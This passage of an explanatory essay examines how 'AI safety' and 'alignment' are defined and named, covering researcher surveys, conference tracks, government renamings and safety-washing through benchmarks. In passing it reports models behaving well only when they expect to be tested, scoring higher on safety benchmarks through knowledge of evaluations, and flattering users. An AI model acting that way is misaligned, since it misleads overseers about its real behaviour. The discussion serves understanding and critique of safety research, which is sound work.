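O'Donovan and colleagues see the 3.4% as a corrective to what they regard as AI safety's focus on long-term, speculative risks. It does show that few of these researchers put extinction first. But no worry came close to a majority, and someone who wrote "misinformation" may also have been worried about extinction. The answers don't show what anyone thinks of the names either. "Alignment and control" was the team's label for a group of answers, and the people who wrote them may not have used either word. The team warns against reading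 too much into the results, since people interested in such questions were probably more likely to respond. The answers are also more than two years old, and AI has become far more capable since then.

Asking researchers for a probability gives a different impression again. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, roughly 40% put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 10%, according to Field. O'Donovan and colleagues criticise that survey for treating researchers as forecasters, which they think hides how uncertain and varied researchers' views are. The three results are compatible, because a researcher can think that her colleagues should be concerned about catastrophe, put its chance above 10%, and worry most about something that is already happening.

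### The names researchers use

Everyday usage can show which names researchers accept, but not why they accept them. In *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, David Krueger recalls a researcher telling him, "I just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff". Krueger thinks the same person might have said the opposite five years earlier. This is only one conversation, but it is striking because some people had chosen "safety" to make the subject sound respectable. In *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, he attributes the change to language models turning alignment into a practical problem. If he is right, researchers accepted the word because it had become useful to them, and its supporters' arguments mattered little.

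AAAI's annual conference has made a similar change. In 2023 it introduced a special track, a separate stream of papers with its own reviewing criteria, called "Safe and Robust AI". AAAI's *Call for Papers for the Special Track on Safe and Robust AI* covered the safety and robustness of systems already used in areas such as medicine and robotics, and warned that their limitations could cause "catastrophic failures". The next year AAAI called the track "Safe, Robust and Responsible AI". For 2025 AAAI announced a track on "AI Alignment", whose papers fill a 586-page volume. The AAAI (2025) proceedings list only one other special track, on AI for social impact.

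The alignment track continues as one of three technical tracks at the AAAI conference planned for February 2027. AAAI (2026) says in its call for papers that it wants alignment problems to stand "on the same level as more traditional AI capabilities research". One of the two chairs, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, worked with Russell on the off-switch problem.

However, the organisers have not narrowed the subject to match the name. They invite papers on robustness, governance, chatbots that flatter their users, the effects of AI on jobs, and AI systems that do AI research. They also ask reviewers whether a paper addresses a problem central to developing "safe and secure AI systems, aligned with human values". A researcher who prefers the word "safety" could submit much the same paper as before.

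Other organisers have given the word less prominence. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) listed "societal considerations including fairness, safety, privacy" among its topics for both 2026 and 2027. The category for 2026 submissions began with "alignment" but also included fairness, safety, privacy and societal considerations. One paper in it was about training a model on data from many devices without collecting the data in one place. An author can therefore choose this category without accepting any particular name for her work.

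Names may also matter because they separate groups of researchers. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) analysed 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. It classified papers by counting keywords from two lists, one with terms such as "AI safety" and "reward hacking", the other with terms such as "responsible AI", "trustworthy AI" and "algorithmic bias". It found that 83.1% of collaborations were between authors in the same group.

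The division is less complete than that figure suggests. Among authors with at least two papers, 51% had used terms from both lists. Roytburg and Miller also counted how many pairs of authors were connected by a chain of up to five collaborations. Of the pairs with one safety author and one ethics author, 16.9% were connected, compared with the 21.5% expected if the labels were random. But pairs of two ethics authors were connected even less often, at 15.0%.

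Even where the groups do keep apart, their different vocabularies may not be the reason. People who study reward hacking and people who study racial bias in hiring software work on different problems and often trained in different disciplines. Roytburg and Miller also put "AI safety" and "AI alignment research" on the same list, so their results can't show which of those two names researchers prefer.

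## How the meanings changed and what passes as safety work

When machine-learning researchers adopted the word "alignment", many of them used it in a narrower sense than its first users had. Meanwhile, "safety" came to cover more and more kinds of harm. Critics say both changes have made it easier to present ordinary product development as work that protects people.

### "Alignment" after GPT-3

GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, was a language model trained only to predict the next word of text from the internet. It did not follow instructions, though a clever user could get useful work out of it. *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* gives an example in which someone types a list that pairs "strawberry" with "fraise" and "orange" with "orange", then adds "apple" with nothing after it. GPT-3 would probably continue with "pomme". It could translate, but it did not tend to do so when asked.

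Developers fixed this with further training. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people say which of a model's answers they prefer, and training makes similar answers more likely. Researchers called this training "alignment" because it taught the model to act as if it wanted to follow instructions.

Christiano had used "alignment" to mean that an AI was trying to do what people want, but many researchers now used it for getting a language model to do what people want, whatever its motives. A model that gives bad advice only because it doesn't know any better is aligned in Christiano's sense but not in the newer one. The reverse is true of a model that behaves well only because it expects to be tested.

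In April 2025 more than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore to discuss research priorities in AI safety. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) defines alignment as making AI meet "intended behaviour, goals, and values", and adds that "current emphasis tends to be on behaviour". This is the organisers' impression, not a count of papers. Still, one of the eight organisers was Russell, who had helped to spread the word "alignment" in its older sense.

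"Misalignment" has also become loose. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) points out that some people use it for a departure from a target set in advance, and others for any behaviour that proves harmful. He imagines an AI that invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in the year 2000. Its makers would have had good reason to call it aligned. If transformers later caused severe harm, anyone who judged by results would have to call the same AI misaligned, although nothing about it had changed. This is a problem for the outcome sense of alignment, which MIRI favoured.

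### Whether an aligned system is a safe one

Krueger thinks the confusions around "alignment" all make matters look better than they are. The most important confusion is probably between alignment and *assurance*, which means showing with evidence that a system is as aligned as its makers say. Developers train a model by trial and error, much as people train a dog with treats, rather than writing goals into it, and they can't easily check what goals it has learned. Krueger argues that when a company says its model is aligned, it means only that the model seems aligned to its staff.

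He describes four other confusions:

- People call models "aligned" as if this were a yes-or-no matter. Every model misbehaves sometimes, and nobody knows how much misbehaviour is tolerable.
- They treat success with tools that wait for instructions as if it applied to agents that act on their own, which would need a much better grasp of human values.
- They assume that present methods will work on superintelligent systems, even though other AIs may design those systems and they may work quite differently.
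- They assume that solving alignment would prevent catastrophe. An AI could be perfectly aligned with a company that cares about profit and not about people.

Krueger doesn't count how often researchers make these mistakes, and the mistakes may not all be in the same direction. If people call every harmful accident "misalignment", as Großmann fears, they may also blame a model's motives for failures that had other causes.

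Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer, objects to treating alignment as a form of safety. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) classes alignment as a *system requirement*, a statement of what the people responsible for a system want it to do. A self-driving car, for example, must get into the correct lane before a turn, but it could do this every time and still cause crashes. A safety requirement limits the harm the car may do. For instance, the car must not cross a lane boundary if that would force another driver, travelling legally, to brake, accelerate or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared.

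Khlaaf concludes that developers who equate safety with a system doing what they intended have given up on safety, because the intention may be harmful. The AI that emptied the sea for its owner did what he wanted. Her criticism applies most strongly to alignment defined as intended behaviour, and less to alignment defined by outcomes, which already counts that result as a failure. But she adds that engineers would need a separate risk assessment even if a system's values were good, since well-meant designs also have unforeseen effects.

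In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) apply the same criticism to assurance. In industries such as nuclear power, a *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. It has to meet a threshold set by someone other than the people making the case. At the strictest of four standard levels, a safety function may fail at most once in 10,000 times it is needed. AI companies have borrowed the term for claims such as "this model will not cause a large-scale catastrophe", without defining "large-scale catastrophe" or giving a numerical threshold.

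Krueger and Khlaaf agree that developers have not shown their systems to be safe, but they disagree about what the danger is. Krueger's main worry is extinction, while Khlaaf and Myers West call existential risks speculative and think that talk of them has helped companies avoid ordinary engineering standards.

### How "safety" came to cover more

*Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) describes how the meaning of "safety" has broadened, using the psychologist Nick Haslam's idea that concepts to do with harm tend to expand in two directions. "Bullying", for example, once meant repeated, deliberate aggression by a child against a weaker one. It came to include new kinds of behaviour, such as online harassment, and milder behaviour, such as a single, unintentionally unkind act.

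Safety engineering commonly defines safety as freedom from unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. AI safety has since come to cover new kinds of harm, such as hiring software that discriminates against women, as well as milder harm. Engineers used to count only severe psychological injury, such as trauma, but researchers now propose safety tests for a chatbot's effect on its users' emotional wellbeing.

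Fearnley and Habli also list existential risk among the new kinds of harm, but that classification depends heavily on their starting point. Safety engineers have always been concerned mainly with death, so human extinction could equally be an extreme case of a familiar harm. For people who adopted the name "AI safety" because they feared extinction, it was the original subject, and bias and wellbeing came later.

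The expansion has had some benefits, because engineers look for a wider range of dangers and have to say which ones they mean. It has also caused disputes. After the British government's AI Safety Summit in 2023, the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas complained that safety now included "pretty much all values under the sun". The journalist Reed Albergotti compared the expansion to making America's workplace-safety regulator responsible for preventing discrimination as well as injuries.

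In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend the broad meaning. They propose that research belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce any kind of harm from AI systems. This definition would still exclude projects that use AI to improve people's lives and most research on political power and legitimacy.

They argue that the same research often bears on both small and large harms. A language model can write hate speech and explain how to make a bomb because its training data contained both. If the field covered only future catastrophes, two teams could run similar experiments on a present-day model and only the team that mentioned future systems would be doing "AI safety". They also reject the idea that AI safety is simply a branch of safety engineering, partly because engineers have no precedent for autonomous machines with goals of their own.

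They also argue, on practical grounds, that a broad field could choose projects by how much harm they are likely to prevent, whereas a narrow one would rule some out in advance. They answer the worry that work on catastrophes would suffer by saying that it would still come first if it prevented the most harm, though they suspect other work would prevent more.

This reply assumes that a broad field would choose projects on merit. Harding and Kirk-Giannini themselves note that research on existing systems is much easier to do and to assess. That is a good reason to do it, but also a reason to expect researchers in a broad field to drift towards it even if other work mattered more.

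### Governments drop the word

While academics argued about how much "safety" should cover, some governments stopped using the word. In February 2025 Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. In a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on risks "with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks and fraud. He said its work "won't change", according to UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*, but his department, DSIT (2025), called the change a "reset".

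The institute's work changed somewhat. It gained a team on criminal misuse, and the government said that it would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech", as eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* reported. According to Fearnley and Habli, in 2024 the institute still listed biased outputs and systemic discrimination as relevant to safety. The concern about losing control of AI remained. A ministerial statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025) warned that risks might also come "from the models themselves". The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025) took the institute's partnership with a defence laboratory as a sign that the government was turning to military uses of AI.

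In December 2025 the International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to the group's "evolving priorities" but does not explain why the new name omits "safety". The members had been comparing evaluation methods since 2024 and planned to continue, so there is little sign that their work changed. In the United States, President Trump's order of 29 September 2026 tells federal agencies to call AI itself "Super Intelligence", a term he thinks better captures its promise. Hendrix (2026) gives the history in *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?*

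### Safety-washing

Companies "greenwash" when they make themselves look better for the environment than they are. By one hostile account, the oil company Chevron spent little on a two-acre butterfly reserve in California and many millions on television advertisements about it. In 2022 a writer on an online forum for alignment researchers proposed the word "safetywashing" for the same practice in AI, though one reader remembered AI ethicists using it in 2018.

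The writer argued that as alignment attracted more money and attention, more people would gain by presenting their projects as alignment work. One example was a start-up that was training AI to operate every software interface in the world and called this the "safest path to general intelligence". The writer admitted to knowing the company only from its website.

Others worried that the accusation of "safety-washing" could become a way to attack people who prefer a different approach. Anyone can measure a company's carbon emissions, but researchers do not agree on how to make AI safe. Someone who doubts that AI will cause extinction, and works on preventing errors in medical software, can honestly call that AI safety.

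Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, looked for a more objective test. AI researchers measure progress with benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. If a model's score on a safety benchmark rises whenever the model becomes more capable in general, a company can train a bigger model and announce that it has made AI safer. The team checked for this in four steps:

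1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks of general ability, in subjects such as mathematics and medicine. They rescaled each benchmark to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that all 12 were comparable.
2. They used principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted combination of scores on which the models differ most. This one combination accounted for 70.8% of the variation between the models.
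3. They gave each model a capability score by multiplying its 12 results by the weights and adding them up. Llama-3 70B, a large model from Meta, scored 4.58, and a very small model called Qwen-1.5 0.5B scored −7.56.
4. They ranked the models by capability and again by their results on a safety benchmark, and calculated how well the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means the same order, 0% means no overall tendency either way, and −100% means the reverse order.

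For comparison, the correlation between the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American university entrance tests, is 81.5%. Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 40% as low.

| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving the kind of answers people prefer | 78.7% |
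| Discrim-Eval | Treating people equally in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding social stereotypes | 28.5% |
| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |

About half of the safety benchmarks largely tracked capability. On the sycophancy test, more capable models did worse.

Small differences in how researchers measure something can matter a great deal. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right on 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence. One common measure, the Brier score, adds a penalty for poor calibration to a second penalty, *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance that the model is right. Suppose one model has 60% confidence in every answer and is right 60% of the time, and another has 95% confidence and is right 95% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first gets a penalty of 0.24 and the second only 0.0475,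 because the second is more accurate. Across chat models, the Brier score's correlation with accuracy was 95.5%, against 20.1% for a measure of calibration alone.

Ren and colleagues also describe the misuse of a bias benchmark called BBQ. It contains ambiguous questions, which test whether a model falls back on stereotypes, and control questions, whose answers are in the text. Results on the control questions had a 76.8% correlation with capability, but Google DeepMind presented them as a measure of safety.

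### What the correlations leave open

A benchmark whose scores rise with capability can still measure something important. For example, a model that understands ethics better may well be safer in some situations. Ren and colleagues would answer that such properties will probably improve anyway as models become more capable, so safety researchers should work on problems that greater capability will not solve. They also warn that more capable models are not safer overall, since they contain more knowledge about making weapons.

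The correlations may also be high because the companies that can afford to train the largest models spend the most on making them behave well, in which case safety work would deserve some of the credit. This does not seem to be the whole explanation, because the correlation for MT-Bench was still 64.2% among base models, which have not had the later training that turns them into chat assistants.

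The figures may also be out of date, because the models tested were far weaker than today's. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a summary of the study, says that correlations can change as models improve. For example, scores on a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions tracked capability less closely among weaker models. The summary also says that a benchmark that correlates highly with capability may be a poor test of the property it is meant to measure.

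In a 2026 experiment by Deckenbach and colleagues, which Großmann describes, models trained on texts about evaluation procedures refused harmful requests more often on safety benchmarks. A model can therefore score higher because it knows more about tests, even if it is no safer in ordinary use.

### Whether another name would help

"Alignment" seems at least as open to safety-washing as "safety". People prefer capable assistants, so a model that gets better at summarising documents or writing code also becomes more "aligned" with their preferences. Critics call this "business alignment". Ren and colleagues list that criticism among several verbal arguments they distrust, but their MT-Bench result is consistent with it.

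They did not test "beneficial", which is probably even easier to claim, since almost any useful product benefits somebody. Russell's phrase "provably beneficial" would be harder to misuse because it requires a theorem with stated assumptions.

A narrower definition might not stop the practice either. Under a broad definition, a company can call a politer chatbot a safety improvement. But Harding and Kirk-Giannini warn that if "AI safety" covered only future catastrophes, companies could talk about those while resisting rules on the harm their products do now.

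The causes that Ren and colleagues identify would also remain if the field were renamed. Companies want good publicity, researchers want grants, and people tend to assume that anything a well-known safety team publishes is about safety. These incentives lead people to make misleading claims, and a vague word makes it easier.

One proposed remedy is the "X-Risk Sheet", a questionnaire that researchers fill in for papers they claim would reduce existential risk. They have to explain how the work would do so and give evidence that it does more than make AI more capable. The research group of Dan Hendrycks, who later co-wrote *Safetywashing*, introduced the questionnaire in 2022.

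A critic replied that the sheets resembled the safety forms he had filled in as a psychology student. Most students did what they wanted, then made the form fit just before the deadline so that the faculty would let them go ahead. He thought that almost any AI paper could be connected to existential risk somehow, and gave as an example one of the group's own sheets, for a paper on using AI to forecast events. He had spent about two years building a forecasting platform before deciding that such work did little for alignment. He feared that if the sheets became common, researchers with nothing to say about safety would feel obliged to say something, which would increase safety-washing.

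A member of Hendrycks's group accepted that people would exploit the sheet, but thought they already exploited vagueness and personal influence more. Without the sheet, the forecasting researchers could have told funders privately that their work helped safety, and the critic would have had no written claim to attack. He suggested requiring the sheet only for papers that were already presented as safety work or whose authors wanted safety funding.
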